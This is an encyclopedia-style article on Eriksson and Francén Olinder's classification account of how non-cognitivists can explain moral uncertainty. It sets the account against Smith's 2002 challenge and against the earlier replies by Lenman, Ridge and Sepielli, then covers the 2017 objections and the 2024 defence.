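# Eriksson and Francén Olinder's classification account of moral uncertainty for non-cognitivists

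## The problem of moral uncertainty for non-cognitivists, 2002 to 2012

Metaethics is the branch of philosophy that studies what moral judgements are. It covers what state of mind someone is in when she thinks that lying is wrong, and what "lying is wrong" means. Cognitivists hold that moral judgements are beliefs, while non-cognitivists hold that they are not beliefs but desire-like attitudes, such as disapproval. Most non-cognitivists also accept expressivism, the view that a moral sentence gets its meaning from the state of mind it expresses. On this view, "lying is wrong" expresses disapproval of lying, much as "it is raining" expresses the belief that it is raining.

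People are often unsure about moral questions, which is hard for non-cognitivists to explain. Cognitivists can treat moral doubt like doubt about the weather, as belief held with less than full confidence. Non-cognitivists deny that moral judgments are beliefs, so they need another explanation. In *Non-Cognitivism and the Classification Account of Moral Uncertainty*, Eriksson and Francén Olinder (2016) proposed that the most persistent kind of moral doubt is doubt about how to classify an act. They were answering a challenge raised in 2002, and several earlier replies to it had run into problems.

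Only some moral doubt is hard for non-cognitivists to explain. A cook who thinks it wrong to cause needless pain, but does not know whether lobsters feel pain, is unsure whether boiling a lobster alive is wrong. Facts about lobsters would settle the matter. Eriksson and Francén Olinder call this derivative moral uncertainty, which comes from doubt about an act's non-moral features. The cook has no doubt that causing needless pain is a wrong-making property, meaning a non-moral feature that makes an act wrong. Fundamental moral uncertainty is doubt about whether an act's features are wrong-making, and it can remain when a person knows every non-moral fact. In *Moral Uncertainty*, MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020) give the example of Alice, who could spend £20 on eating out or on four bed nets that would protect eight children from malaria for two years. She knows exactly what the money would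 do, but not whether she is obliged to give it away, because she does not know how strong her obligations to distant strangers are.

### Smith's argument

Michael Smith (2004) posed the challenge in *Evaluation, Uncertainty, and Motivation*, which first appeared in 2002. He calls evaluative judgement "Janus-faced" because it resembles both belief and desire. A person can hold such a judgement with more or less confidence and justification, as she can a belief, but it can also lead her to act without any further desire. Cognitivists take the belief-like features for granted and have to work to explain the motivation. Non-cognitivists have to explain the belief-like features instead, and Smith argues that they cannot fully explain them.

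The problem concerns three ways in which moral judgements vary. Certitude is how confident a person is in the judgement. In *Attitudinal Ambivalence*, Makins (2021) reports being more confident that it would be right to save a drowning child than that one should give most of one's wealth to development charities. Importance is how good, bad, right or wrong the person judges the thing to be. Makins is equally confident that lying is wrong and that torturing the innocent is wrong, but thinks torture is much worse. Robustness is how stable the person's confidence is under new information and reflection.

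With those terms in hand, the argument runs as follows.

1. Moral judgements vary in certitude, importance and robustness, and these can come apart.
2. A desire varies in only two relevant ways, in its strength and in its stability over time.
3. If moral judgements were desires, some feature of a desire would have to play the part of each of the three.
4. Stability can play the part of robustness. That leaves strength to play the parts of both certitude and importance.
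5. Strength cannot do both, since certitude and importance vary independently.
6. So moral judgements are not desires.

Björkholm (2018) notes in *Moralisk övertygelsegrad och kognitivismens eventuella överlägsenhet* that Lars Bergström had outlined the point in a Swedish textbook in 1990.

Step 5 carries the weight, and a small example shows why it holds. Imagine a person with these four views.

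| | Minor wrong | Grave wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Sure** | Not paying a small tax | Torturing an innocent person |
| **Unsure** | Telling a white lie | Eating factory-farmed chicken |

If the strength of her disapproval is her certitude, she disapproves equally of the unpaid tax and the torture, and nothing in her attitudes marks torture as worse. If strength is importance instead, she disapproves just as strongly of the chicken dinner as of the torture, and her attitudes no longer reflect her doubt about the chicken. Combining the two doesn't help. If strength is certitude (from 0 to 1) multiplied by importance (from 0 to 100), a wrong she is sure of but thinks minor might score 0.9 × 10, and one she doubts but thinks grave might score 0.1 × 90. Both come to 9. That score may predict how hard she will try to avoid each act, but nobody could work out from it how certain she is or how grave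 she thinks the act would be.

A cognitivist can account for both quantities by saying that a person believes, with some degree of confidence, that an act is wrong to some degree. The degree of confidence is a feature of her believing, while the degree of wrongness is part of what she believes. Critics can fairly object that cognitivists have no agreed theory of what a degree of belief is, and Ridge, one of the non-cognitivists discussed below, later based a reply on that objection. Björkholm accepts the objection but still thinks cognitivists have the advantage, because they can apply the right theory, whatever it is, to moral beliefs without changing it.

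Makins notes that a committed non-cognitivist might deny the first premise and say that people do not really have moral certitude as well as a sense of importance. MacAskill and colleagues find this denial incredible and point out that leading non-cognitivists do not want to make it. Simon Blackburn, Lenman and Ridge accept that people can be more or less certain in their moral judgements and that a theory should explain how. So the dispute has mostly been about the second premise, or about whether desires are all that non-cognitivists can appeal to.

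In *Om moraliska övertygelsers styrka och emotivismens svaghet*, Bykvist and Olson (2010) argue that certitude cannot be a kind of robustness, meaning how hard a view is to change, because people can have either without the other. The moral weathervane is quite certain that euthanasia is wrong and argues for that view heatedly, but would drop it after a little argument. The dogmatist is not at all certain that euthanasia is wrong, but would be very hard to persuade otherwise.

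Smith himself considered another solution, which stacks one desire on another. On this view, to judge that one ought to keep promises is to desire to desire to keep them. Certitude is the strength of the upper desire, and importance is the strength of the lower. Smith saw no reason to assign them this way rather than the reverse, and Lenman (2003), in *Non-Cognitivism and the Dimensions of Evaluative Judgement*, reports a further difficulty that Smith raised. The person only wants to have the lower desire, so it does not itself motivate, and a strong upper desire would always beat a weak one, whatever the strengths of the lower desires. In practice, great confidence about a small matter sometimes outweighs faint confidence about a large one, and sometimes the reverse happens. MacAskill and colleagues add a case in which a demon will harm your family unless you desire to keep all your promises.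 You would then strongly want to have that desire, but you would be no surer than before that promises matter.

### Lenman and Ridge add a belief

The two earliest replies appeared together in January 2003, in an online review forum at Brown University. Ridge (2003), in *Certitude, Importance and Robustness for Non-Cognitivists*, identified the assumption that both replies reject, which is Smith's assumption that non-cognitivists may appeal only to features of desires. Non-cognitivists deny only that moral judgements are beliefs about how things stand morally. They can still let a moral judgement include a belief about how things stand non-morally, provided that this belief does not determine what would make the judgement true. Like any other belief, it comes in degrees, and certitude can be its degree.

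In the simplest version, a utilitarian's judgement that a vegetarian diet is right combines a general approval of whatever maximises happiness with a belief that vegetarianism does so. This explains only the cook's sort of doubt, which is about the belief. If the utilitarian starts to wonder whether happiness is what matters, the judgement contains no belief about that to be unsure of.

Lenman's version can accommodate both certitude and importance. To wonder whether abortion is wrong is to wonder what attitude one would take to it if one were improved in certain ways. A non-cognitivist must be able to describe these improvements without moral words, for example as being fully informed and very clever. The person's wish to be guided by that improved self supplies the desire-like part of the judgement. Certitude is confidence about what the improved self would want, and importance is how strongly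 that self would want it. Lenman, for example, is quite sure that Improved Lenman would like him to give up smoking, but has no idea whether Improved Lenman thinks it is high time he married.

The account also treats the strength of a person's actual desire to follow the improved self as a measure of how much she cares about doing what she judges right. She may care rather little, so the account allows for weakness of will and can explain how depression might reduce her interest in morality without changing her moral opinions.

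Krister Bykvist and Jonas Olson objected in 2009 that fundamental uncertainty is still missing, and MacAskill and colleagues, including Bykvist, restate the objection. However the improved self is described in non-moral terms, a person can be certain that this self would approve of an act and still doubt whether its approval is any sign that the act is right. Alice might be sure that a cleverer, better-informed Alice would go out to dinner, and wonder whether that Alice had merely grown callous. Lenman had partly anticipated this objection. He allowed that a person's trust in an improved self may falter, because that self might not endorse her deferring to it; perhaps people who acquire the qualities she admires come to think less of them. But what the improved self would think is a psychological question, and the moral doubt can arise again once she knows the answer.

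Ridge's 2003 reply is similar, but uses an ideal advisor in place of the improved self. Ridge was more careful than Smith about who the advisor is. The Muggletonians, a religious sect, held reason and knowledge to be deeply pernicious, and Richard Holton says they would have regarded their fully informed selves as something like Satan. Yet they were not confused about the word "good". Ridge therefore builds no particular description of the advisor into the word's meaning, and lets each speaker's own attitudes determine which advisor's recommendations she favours. A believer might follow an advisor who cares about the word of God, while someone else might follow one who cares about equality.

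Ridge also raised the obvious objection that his account does not explain a person's confidence in her conception of the good itself, since it treats that conception as a pro-attitude and not a belief. He answered that the problem affects only a narrow range of cases, and that ordinary people may not understand a question such as how confident they are in their concept of goodness as what God would command. The first part of this answer has some force, because much of Alice's uncertainty could be recast as doubt about what her advisor would say. But the second is hard to accept, because plenty of people with no philosophical training have wondered whether God's commanding a thing is enough to make it good.

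By 2007 Ridge had a different answer. In the passage that MacAskill and colleagues quote, an agent's certainty that she should do something consists of her ordinary certainty that the relevant advisor would approve and the relative strength of her pro-attitude towards acts that such an advisor would approve of. The wavering believer can therefore become less certain of what she should do while remaining as sure as ever of what God commands, because her desire to do what God commands has weakened relative to her other desires. Ridge chose relative strength so that depression, which weakens all of a person's desires together, would not reduce her certainty about what she should do.

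Bykvist and Olson's 2009 objection targets that choice. The natural way to measure a desire's relative strength is to divide its strength by a weighted average of the strengths of the person's other desires. Say a person's desire to follow the advisor has strength 10 and her other desires average 5, which gives a ratio of 2. If she then falls in love and the average rises to 10, the ratio drops to 1, and her moral certitude falls even though she has had no new thoughts about ethics. A stronger craving for ice cream would have the same effect on a smaller scale, and losing the craving would make her more certain. If Ridge uses absolute strength instead, falling in love no longer lowers her certitude, but depression eliminates all of a person's moral certitude, which is the result Ridge set out to avoid.

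Ridge never specified the function, so the ratio is a reconstruction. The proposal still fails, because falling in love will have this effect on any measure by which a desire loses relative strength when competing desires grow stronger.

Scale is another difficulty. Certitude runs from 0 (complete uncertainty) to 1 (complete certainty). Indifference might serve as the zero point for desire, but desire has no obvious maximum, since one can always imagine wanting something more. People also easily compare moral with non-moral confidence, and can be more certain that 2 + 2 = 4 than that utilitarianism is true. MacAskill and colleagues ask what it would mean for a plain belief to be stronger than the second certainty if that certainty is part belief and part desire.

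### Sepielli's two attitudes

Andrew Sepielli's 2012 reply does without the added belief. It borrows from Mark Schroeder's work on a different problem for expressivists, how to explain what moral words mean inside complex sentences. Bykvist and Olson's *Against the Being For Account of Normative Certitude* (2012) illustrates this problem with negation. Jon thinks that murdering is wrong. If he also thought that murdering was not wrong, he would be contradicting himself. A traditional expressivist might say that the first thought is disapproval of murdering and the second is tolerance of it, but it is unclear why disapproval and tolerance of the same thing should be inconsistent. Schroeder replaced the single attitude with two, being for and blaming. To think murder wrong is to be *for* blaming for murder, and to think it not wrong is to be *for* not blaming for murder. The inconsistency is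 now plainly between blaming and not blaming.

Sepielli noticed that being for something and blaming can each vary in strength. Certitude is how strongly a person is for blaming, and importance is how severe the blaming is. Someone who is highly certain that not paying taxes is a minor wrong is strongly for blaming people mildly for it. Someone who suspects that eating factory-farmed chicken is a major wrong is weakly for blaming people severely for it. The account distinguishes all four boxes of the table above, so Smith's original argument no longer applies. It also allows for fundamental doubt, since neither attitude is a belief about what an advisor would say. In both respects it was the best reply so far.

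Bykvist and Olson traced most of the trouble with Sepielli's account to the attitude of being for, which Schroeder describes as a motivating state akin to desire. If it is such a state, a person who becomes listless will probably be less for praising charity work, and Sepielli must conclude that she is now less certain that charity work is right. Yet listlessness does not make her any less certain that 2 + 2 = 4. Lenman's and Ridge's accounts had both avoided this result. The demon example also applies to Sepielli's account. If the demon will torture your family unless you are for praising some practice, you may come to be very much for praising it without changing your opinion of the practice.

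Sepielli made an ingenious proposal for supplying the missing maximum. In probability theory, the probability that something will happen is 1, and nothing can be more probable than that. By analogy, Sepielli sets at 1 the degree to which a person is for *either blaming or not blaming* for an act. But someone who is for blaming for broken promises to degree 0.8 must then be more for (blaming or not blaming) than for blaming. Bykvist and Olson give the parallel example of a person who is for being happy, but slightly more for being free. She would have to be more for (being happy or not being happy) than for being happy.

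The oddity arises because probability and preference treat disjunctions differently. Adding an alternative to a proposition can never lower its probability, so "A or not-A" always has the highest probability. Preference follows disjunction interpolation, the principle that if a person likes X at least as much as not-X, then "X or not-X" ranks no higher than X and no lower than not-X. Sepielli needs being for to obey the rule for probability while remaining the sort of state that moves people to act. Bykvist and Olson allow that being for may differ from the everyday attitude of the same name, but they could not find a difference that would remove the absurdity.

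Bykvist and Olson also doubt that degrees of being for could be meaningfully calibrated against degrees of ordinary belief, even if both scales ran from 0 to 1, because the two attitudes are so different. Schroeder had suggested a view that would leave only one attitude to measure, on which believing that something is so is itself a matter of being for proceeding as if it were. But on that view, listlessness and demons would disturb a person's confidence in arithmetic too, and expressivists would lose the contrast between belief and desire that first drew them away from cognitivism.

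A decade of exchanges had by 2012 produced no reply that met every objection, but it had made fairly clear what a successful one would need to do:

- cover fundamental doubt, including doubt about whether an advisor's approval is a sign of rightness;
- keep certitude separate from importance;
- make sense of being more certain of a sum than of a moral theory, or the reverse;
- supply a minimum and a maximum, so that certitude can run from 0 to 1;
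- leave a person's certitude alone when depression or listlessness weakens her desires.

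## The classification account of 2016

Earlier replies had tied certitude to a desire, which a low mood or a rival wish could disturb, or to a belief about an advisor, which left out fundamental doubt. Eriksson and Francén Olinder, both philosophers at the University of Gothenburg, also tied it to a belief, but one about classification. On their account, someone who knows everything about an act and still doubts whether it is wrong is unsure how to classify it. Ruokonen (2020), in *We are all smug*, a Helsinki master's thesis on moral uncertainty, sets out the reasoning behind the proposal and notes that, like Lenman's, it explains certitude entirely by a belief.

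### From chairs to wrongs

The argument begins with non-moral doubts. Suppose a café owner is listing her furniture for an insurer. She has measured the very low backs of some seats to the millimetre, but can't decide whether to list the seats as chairs or stools. Ruokonen reports that Eriksson and Francén Olinder use a seat like this as their example and call a person in her position fundamentally chair-uncertain. If she had only glimpsed the seats under a dust sheet, her doubt would have been derivative, and lifting the sheet would have ended it.

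The argument of *Non-Cognitivism and the Classification Account of Moral Uncertainty* has four steps.

1. A person can know all the relevant features of a thing and still doubt whether a non-moral concept fits it.
2. The natural way to understand this doubt is as classificatory uncertainty.
3. The psychological factors behind fundamental moral doubt are analogous to the factors behind this non-moral doubt.
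4. So the best way to understand fundamental moral doubt is as classificatory uncertainty too.

The third step depends on what makes people hesitate, and one factor is conceptual indeterminacy. Most people apply "bachelor" at once to an unmarried plumber of thirty, but pause when asked whether the Pope is a bachelor. Even if they decide that he is, they answer more slowly because he is far from the central cases. For some cases, a person's standard may not settle the matter at all. Moral standards seem to have central and outlying cases too. For example, lying to sell a car with bad brakes is a central case of a wrongful lie, while falsely praising a hideous jumper from one's grandmother is an outlying one.

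Another factor is conceptual opacity. People who have no trouble telling chairs from stools usually can't state the rule they follow. On the view Ruokonen describes, moral standards are opaque in the same way, since a person is disposed to apply them but often can't fully analyze them. When a new case comes up, she has to rely on how it strikes her, which she knows can mislead her. Wishful thinking may have swayed her, or she may react differently in situations she has not considered. She can therefore doubt a verdict even when her standard does settle the case. In *Platitudes and opacity* (2024), Eriksson and Francén Olinder (who now publishes as Francén) used opacity and indeterminacy to explain philosophical doubt more generally.

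The account treats certitude as the person's degree of belief that a case falls under the concept. Distance from the central cases may cause doubt, but it doesn't measure it, because a person can be certain about an untypical case. A penguin is a poor example of a bird, but people who know some zoology don't doubt that it is one. Similarly, someone might find tax evasion an untypical wrong and still be certain that it is wrong.

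This argument is an inference to the best explanation. Similar causes do not always produce the same kind of state, but if people hesitate over whether an act is wrong for much the same reasons as they hesitate over whether an object is a chair, a single explanation of both is attractive. A cognitivist could accept all four steps, and would add that the two kinds of doubt are alike because moral judgements are beliefs. The argument is meant to show that non-cognitivists can explain moral doubt with ideas they already accept, but it gives nobody a reason to become a non-cognitivist.

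### Where certitude goes

Non-cognitivists do not deny that people have beliefs about how to classify things. In Ruokonen's summary, uncertainty on this account is a feature of a descriptive belief that necessarily accompanies the moral judgement, and the judgement itself has no degrees of certainty. Björkholm groups the account with Lenman's and Ridge's, but distinguishes views on which such a belief is part of the moral judgement from views on which it necessarily accompanies a person's approval or disapproval. Lenman and Ridge made the belief part of the judgement, so their theories are hybrid. Eriksson and Francén Olinder hold that it accompanies the attitude, so they can also offer their account to pure expressivists, who think a moral judgement is only a desire-like attitude.

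Different mental states can then play the different roles. The moral judgement is an attitude of disapproval. A person's standard of wrongness is her disposition to disapprove of acts with certain features, even if she can't list them. Certitude is her degree of belief that the standard covers a given act. The strength of her disapproval can therefore serve as importance.

On the classification account, the belief about how an act is classified must not be part of the moral sentence's meaning. Beddor's *Fallibility for Expressivists* explains why expressivists reject a simple form of subjectivism, on which to believe that stealing is wrong is to believe that one disapproves of stealing. A brain scan might give someone reason to believe that she disapproves of stealing, but it would give her no reason to disapprove of it. If "this lie is wrong" reported a belief about how the speaker's standards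 classify the lie, the classification account would be much the same sort of subjectivism. It can remain expressivist if the sentence expresses disapproval and the belief explains only how sure the speaker is. The drawback is that certitude is then no longer, strictly speaking, a property of the moral judgement. Ruokonen points out that the account departs here from Smith, who took certitude to be such a property.

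Eriksson and Francén Olinder argue that the contrast between moral and descriptive doubt is a false dichotomy, and that the useful contrast is between derived and underived doubt. This is their reply to the worry that the account replaces moral doubt with doubt about psychology, since a belief about what one's own standards cover is a descriptive belief. The reply has some force. The café owner's difficulty comes from the state of her concept, but she is wondering about the seats, and it would be odd to tell her that she is really wondering about her own mind.

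The comparison with furniture is also weaker in another way. The café owner can end her doubt by deciding that, for the insurer's purposes, anything with a back under 20 centimetres is a stool, and nobody could say she was mistaken. Few people would be content to settle a moral question that way. Someone who is unsure whether a lie is wrong usually thinks that there is a right answer and that their own standards may not give it.

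### Doubting the standard itself

The 2016 paper makes another proposal for this sort of doubt. Bykvist and Olson (2017), in *Non-Cognitivism and Fundamental Moral Certitude*, call it the projectivist account and treat it as separate from the classification account. As Ruokonen explains it, the doubter treats wrongness as a feature of the world that her standards ought to reflect. She projects her attitude onto the act, much as someone who can't stand snails may feel that the revoltingness is in the snails. This lets her believe, with more or less confidence, that her moral judgement misrepresents how things are, and her doubt consists in that belief.

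Both proposals explain moral doubt by a belief that comes in degrees. On the classification account, the belief is about whether an act fits the person's standards, and it can be true. On the projectivist account, it is about whether her standards fit the world. Non-cognitivists have to regard this second belief as mistaken, since they think moral judgements do not represent the world and so cannot misrepresent it. The classification account requires only that the doubter be able to sort acts, while the projectivist account requires that she also have some view, however vague, of what moral judgements are supposed to do.

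Ruokonen compares the projectivist proposal with one by the philosophers Terry Horgan and Mark Timmons. They consider someone who thinks that one of her moral views might be mistaken even though no improvement in her outlook would lead her to give it up. They hold that she is using moral words in a detached way to make a point about metaphysics, rather than making an ordinary moral judgement. Eriksson and Francén Olinder go further and say that a person who doubts her standards in this way has a false belief.

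The explanation involves an error, but that alone is no objection to it. Many people do seem to think of morality as something they discover, and they could have exactly the doubts they report even if they are wrong about that. It is harder to say whether a non-cognitivist who knows about the error can go on having such doubts, and Bykvist and Olson think the proposal has unacceptable implications.

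### A lie to a dying friend

Nora's friend Tom is dying, and he asks her whether the novel he spent ten years writing is any good. She thinks it is poor. She knows that a kind lie would comfort him, that he will be dead within a week without finding out, and that nobody else will be affected. She also knows that she would be using his trust in her honesty to deceive him. She can't decide whether the lie would be wrong. Shiller's *The Problem of Other Attitudes* describes a similar dilemma about lying to a spouse to prevent needless distress. The lie will leave everyone happier in the long run but will disrespect the spouse's autonomy, and knowing both things does not settle whether it is wrong.

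A cognitivist would say that Nora believes, with a confidence of perhaps 0.6, that the lie would be mildly wrong. If she is also somewhat reluctant to tell it, the cognitivist has to explain this reluctance separately.

Lenman would say that Nora is wondering what an improved Nora would want her to do. She already has the facts, so the improvements that matter are in how well she thinks about them. She is 0.6 confident that Improved Nora would want her to tell Tom the truth, and the importance of telling him is how strongly Improved Nora would want her to. Her motive comes from her wish to be guided by Improved Nora.

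Ridge's later account fits the case less well. On Shiller's reading, Ridge treats fundamental doubt as a degree of indifference, so Nora would be unsure because she has no strong feelings for or against acts with these features. But she might lie awake over the question because she feels strongly both ways.

On the classification account, Nora disapproves of wronging people by deceiving them. She easily recognises clear cases, such as a lie told to get at someone's savings. She is 0.6 confident that the lie to Tom is another case, and the importance she attaches to that lie is the strength of her disapproval of minor deceptions. Her doubt might have any of several sources, including the one for which Eriksson and Francén Olinder need the projectivist proposal.

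| What Nora might be thinking | Source of the doubt | What her belief is about |
|---|---|---|
| "This is hardly what I'd normally call a betrayal." | Indeterminacy | Whether the lie counts as wrong by her standard |
| "Am I letting myself off because the truth would be awkward?" | Opacity | Whether her reaction reflects her standard |
| "I'd call it wrong, but perhaps I've always been wrong about honesty." | Projection | Whether her standard matches what is really wrong |

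Indeterminacy is the most awkward of these for the account. If nothing in Nora's standard settles whether the lie is wrong, it is unclear what she could be 0.6 confident of. She can be unsure while she thinks there may be an answer, but once she accepts that there is none, she is in the café owner's position and might as well just choose whether to call the lie wrong. Opacity does not have this problem, because her standard does classify the lie and she has not worked out how. So the account probably has to explain most lasting moral doubt by opacity.

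### The account against the earlier tests

Eriksson and Francén Olinder claim that their account avoids the problems with earlier replies. This is easy to see for several of the tests, because certitude is now the degree of an ordinary belief. Degrees of belief already have a minimum and a maximum, so there is no need to define a maximal desire. Nora can also be more certain that 2 + 2 = 4 than that the lie is wrong, since she is comparing one belief with another.

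Ruokonen suspects that Bykvist and Olson's arithmetical examples make comparing moral and non-moral confidence look easier than it is. It is less obvious how to compare confidence that it will rain in Helsinki tomorrow with confidence that it is right to help people in need whatever they have done before. Björkholm finds nothing odd in being very sure that giving to charity is right and only moderately sure that it will rain at midsummer. The classification account does not depend on who is right about this, because it makes moral and non-moral confidence as comparable as confidence in any two beliefs.

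Beddor adds a requirement based on the common view among philosophers that a rational person's degrees of confidence obey the laws of probability, in moral matters as in others. If Nora is 0.6 confident that the lie is wrong, she should be 0.4 confident that it isn't. It is doubtful that degrees of desire or disapproval must obey these laws, but on the classification account they don't need to, because the laws apply to her belief. Björkholm allows that more complex forms of non-cognitivism might share cognitivism's advantage of needing only one theory of confidence, and the classification account seems a good candidate.

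The account predicts that depression and listlessness, which weaken desires, will not change certitude. Nora can lose all interest in doing right without changing her mind about which class the lie belongs to. A new love affair or a craving for ice cream doesn't change that belief either. But if importance is the strength of Nora's disapproval, and depression weakens her disapproval of everything, she seems to end up judging torture less grave than she did before. Lenman's account avoids this result because it ties importance to the improved self's wishes. A defender of the classification account could reply that importance depends on how strongly Nora is disposed to disapprove when she is well, which depression need not change.

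To separate certitude from importance, the account has to say more about how people classify acts. It can easily describe someone who is sure that torture and tax evasion are both wrong but disapproves of torture far more. It is harder to describe someone who doubts that eating factory-farmed chicken is wrong but thinks that, if it is, it is very wrong. If she had a single class of wrong acts and disapproved of everything in it equally, her attitude to eating the chicken would be no different from her attitude to a white lie that she also doubts is wrong. Her standards therefore have to sort wrong acts by how serious they are as well. She can then be unsure whether eating the chicken belongs with the acts she strongly condemns and, separately, whether the white lie belongs with those she mildly condemns. The account allows this, since people do sort wrongs in this way.

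The remaining case is fundamental doubt, such as Alice's doubt about whether an improved self's approval of the dinner makes it right. On the classification account, she is wondering whether such an advisor's approval is among the features that her own standard picks out, and she can't tell directly because the standard is opaque. This improves on Lenman's account, which could only treat her doubt as a question about what yet another version of herself would think. But if Alice has worked out exactly what her standard covers, she may still wonder whether it is the right standard to have. She then has no classification left to make, and Eriksson and Francén Olinder can explain her doubt only as the false belief that the standard might misrepresent the world.

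## The 2017 objection and the authors' later work

In a 2017 reply in the same journal, Bykvist and Olson argued that the classification account faces the same problem as its predecessors and that the projectivist account has unacceptable implications. Eriksson and Francén defended the classification account in 2024. They tried to show only that the objections to it fail, not that it is the best account for non-cognitivists, and they did not address the objection to the projectivist account.

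### Sure of the facts, unsure of the verdict

The 2024 defence is more exact about which belief a person's certitude depends on. People approve of acts because of their descriptive features, such as their consequences or the intention behind them. When someone approves of an act, she believes that it has the feature she responds to, and Eriksson and Francén call this her "moral approval-regulating belief". Suppose a woman approves of an act if and only if she thinks it maximises well-being. Her approval-regulating belief is then that the act maximises well-being, even if she has never noticed the pattern. Her certitude that the act is right is the degree of that belief.

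Bykvist and Olson attack the account over just such a utilitarian. In the passage that Eriksson and Francén quote, the argument is roughly this:

1. On the classification account, a utilitarian's doubt about whether an act is right is doubt about whether it maximises happiness.
2. Maximising happiness is a non-moral feature, and one that she takes to make acts right.
3. Eriksson and Francén Olinder themselves call moral doubt derivative when it is due to doubt about such features.
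4. So her doubt is derivative, and the account has not explained fundamental doubt.

Eriksson and Francén answer that this confuses what a doubt is about with where it comes from. The café owner can doubt whether a seat is a chair after measuring it or after only glimpsing it. She doubts the same thing in both cases, but her doubt is derivative only in the second. Since derivative doubt is defined by its source, the reply succeeds against the argument as stated.

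Eriksson and Francén suspect that Bykvist and Olson really have another complaint in mind, one they had already made against Lenman in 2009:

1. A person can be certain that an act maximises well-being and still doubt whether it is right, even if her standard is in fact utilitarian.
2. On the classification account, her doubt consists in being less than certain that the act maximises well-being.
3. She cannot be both certain and less than certain of the same thing.
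4. So the account rules out a doubt that people can have.

This is much harder to answer. Ruokonen presents the 2017 objection similarly, saying that someone can be sure an act has the feature her standard condemns and still wonder whether the standard is correct.

### What opacity can explain

Eriksson and Francén reject the third step. They argue that a person can be certain of something when she thinks of it in one way and unsure of it when she thinks of it in another, if she doesn't realise that she is thinking of the same thing both times.

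Suppose Mira, a housing officer, has one vacant flat. She can give it to a family of five who joined the waiting list in the spring, or to a man who has been on it for nine years. She is certain that giving it to the family would maximise well-being, but not that it would be right. Suppose also that if someone took her through several hundred cases, her answers would show that she approves of acts only when she thinks they maximise well-being, and that long waits matter to her only because they make people miserable. Mira has never been through those cases and doesn't know that she sorts acts by their effect on well-being, so she can be certain about that effect and still hesitate over how to sort this act.

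The idea comes from Michael Smith, whose 2002 paper started the debate. In *The Moral Problem* (1994), Smith answered G. E. Moore's open question argument. Moore argued that, whatever natural property one picks, people can sensibly wonder whether the things that have it are good. They could not wonder this if "good" meant that property, just as nobody who understands the words can wonder whether a parent's mother is a grandmother. Moore concluded that "good" cannot mean anything natural. Smith replied that a correct analysis need not be obvious, because to learn a concept is to acquire dispositions to apply it, and a person can have these without being able to describe them. Philosophers, for example, use the word "knowledge" well but still argue about what knowledge is.

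More reflection doesn't always bring more confidence, either. Eriksson and Francén point out that some philosophers were completely certain that knowledge is justified true belief until Edmund Gettier produced counterexamples. Others may have become unsure when they read his cases, suspecting that the cases could somehow be explained. Mira might likewise become less sure about the flat after thinking about organ transplants.

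Bykvist and Olson's objection has the same form as Moore's, but Smith's reply to Moore may not be available to non-cognitivists, because Smith was defending a form of cognitivism. On his view, "this is right" expresses a belief, and someone can doubt it while accepting a description with the same meaning because she doesn't know that the meanings are the same. Similarly, a person who is unsure whether a seat is a chair holds her doubtful belief under the concept of a chair. It is unclear what concept Mira uses when she hesitates.

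This question leads to a dilemma. If Mira is thinking of the class as acts that maximise well-being, she is already certain that giving the flat to the family belongs in it, so her doubt remains unexplained. If she is thinking of it as the class of right acts, her belief that the act belongs in it looks like a moral belief, but non-cognitivists deny that moral judgements are beliefs. Bykvist and Olson make only the first part of this argument, about descriptive classes. The second part is a reconstruction. It is a natural response to the appeal to opacity, but neither Ruokonen nor Eriksson and Francén report it from the 2017 reply.

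A defender could say that Mira uses a concept for which she has no description. Native speakers sort sentences this way. A speaker who knows no grammatical theory can see every word of an odd sentence and still be unsure whether it is acceptable. She is wondering whether it belongs with the sentences that sound right to her. Mira can wonder in the same way whether giving the flat to the family belongs with certain other acts that come to mind as examples. That thought needn't contain a moral concept, because on this account it is the approval that makes her judgement a moral one. Eriksson and Francén don't say this explicitly, but it fits their insistence that approval-regulating beliefs are not themselves moral beliefs and that people may be unaware of their content.

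Opacity complicates the account's fit with probability theory. Mira is certain of something under one description and perhaps 0.6 confident of it under another. If degrees of belief attach to the facts believed, regardless of how she thinks of them, she has given the same fact two probabilities. This problem isn't specific to non-cognitivism, because it also arises when someone is sure that a glass contains H2O but unsure whether it contains water.

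The account faces a harder test when Mira's standard is no longer opaque to her. Suppose a psychologist does take her through the several hundred cases, and she accepts the result. She now knows her standard and knows that giving the flat to the family meets it. The account implies that she should be certain that giving it to them is right. But she might look at the pattern in her judgments and think that she has been unfair to people who wait.

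Eriksson and Francén could reply that this misgiving is also one of her dispositions. If a sentence fits a linguist's rule but sounds wrong to native speakers, the rule is probably mistaken, and Mira's unease might similarly show that the psychologist has left something out. This is a good reply in many cases, but if it applied in all of them, nobody could ever find fault with her own standard, because any misgiving would only show that she had misdescribed it.

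So opacity answers the 2017 objection in its general form, but it does not help with a doubt like Alice's last one, which is about a standard she already understands.

### What indeterminacy adds

The other explanation is conceptual indeterminacy. In Eriksson and Francén's example, people developed the concept of a chair in a world where seats stood on something, so they never had to decide whether it covered floating seats. The concept of a person may have a similar gap for cases where someone divides into two, and a moral standard might have one for white lies.

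This is little help against Bykvist and Olson. Their objection concerns a person who is certain that the act falls in the relevant class, whereas someone whose standard has a gap has nothing to be certain of. Eriksson and Francén rely on opacity to answer them, and defend indeterminacy against a different critic. Ridge objected in 2018 that wavering over a borderline case isn't uncertainty. When we can't say whether a man with thinning hair is bald, we don't think we are ignorant of some fact, or that further investigation would help.

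Eriksson and Francén reply that people often don't know when their standard fails to settle a case. They expect an act to be either wrong or not wrong, so they take their wavering for ignorance. This would explain how Nora could be 0.6 confident that the lie to Tom is wrong when her standard doesn't settle the matter.

People also close such gaps without noticing. Eriksson and Francén suspect that when philosophers meet a case a concept doesn't cover, they often adjust the concept to suit their theories and experience the change as a discovery. They don't apply this idea to everyday moral standards, but it would be useful to them to do so. The café owner knows that she is only deciding what to call a stool, but Nora might make the same sort of decision about lies to the dying and feel that she had found something out.

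### Doubts that depend on a mistake

Eriksson and Francén still need projection to explain doubts about the standard itself. In 2024 they compare these doubts with a kind of non-moral doubt in which people don't know the underlying nature of a thing. Before anyone knew chemistry, competent speakers could be unsure whether some liquid was water, and reflecting on their concept of water would not have told them that water is H2O. The comparison fails for the doubts that projection has to explain, because water has an underlying nature that speakers could be wrong about, and non-cognitivists deny that wrongness has one.

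Ruokonen's report of the 2017 reply gives the following argument against the projectivist account:

1. On this account, to doubt one's moral standard is to believe that one's moral judgements may misrepresent the world.
2. That is a belief about what moral judgements are, and according to non-cognitivists it is false.
3. People can make moral judgements without having any view on that question.
4. So the belief does not necessarily accompany moral judgements, and certitude cannot in general depend on it.
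5. A non-cognitivist who realises that the belief is false should also give it up, and would then be unable to doubt her standard.

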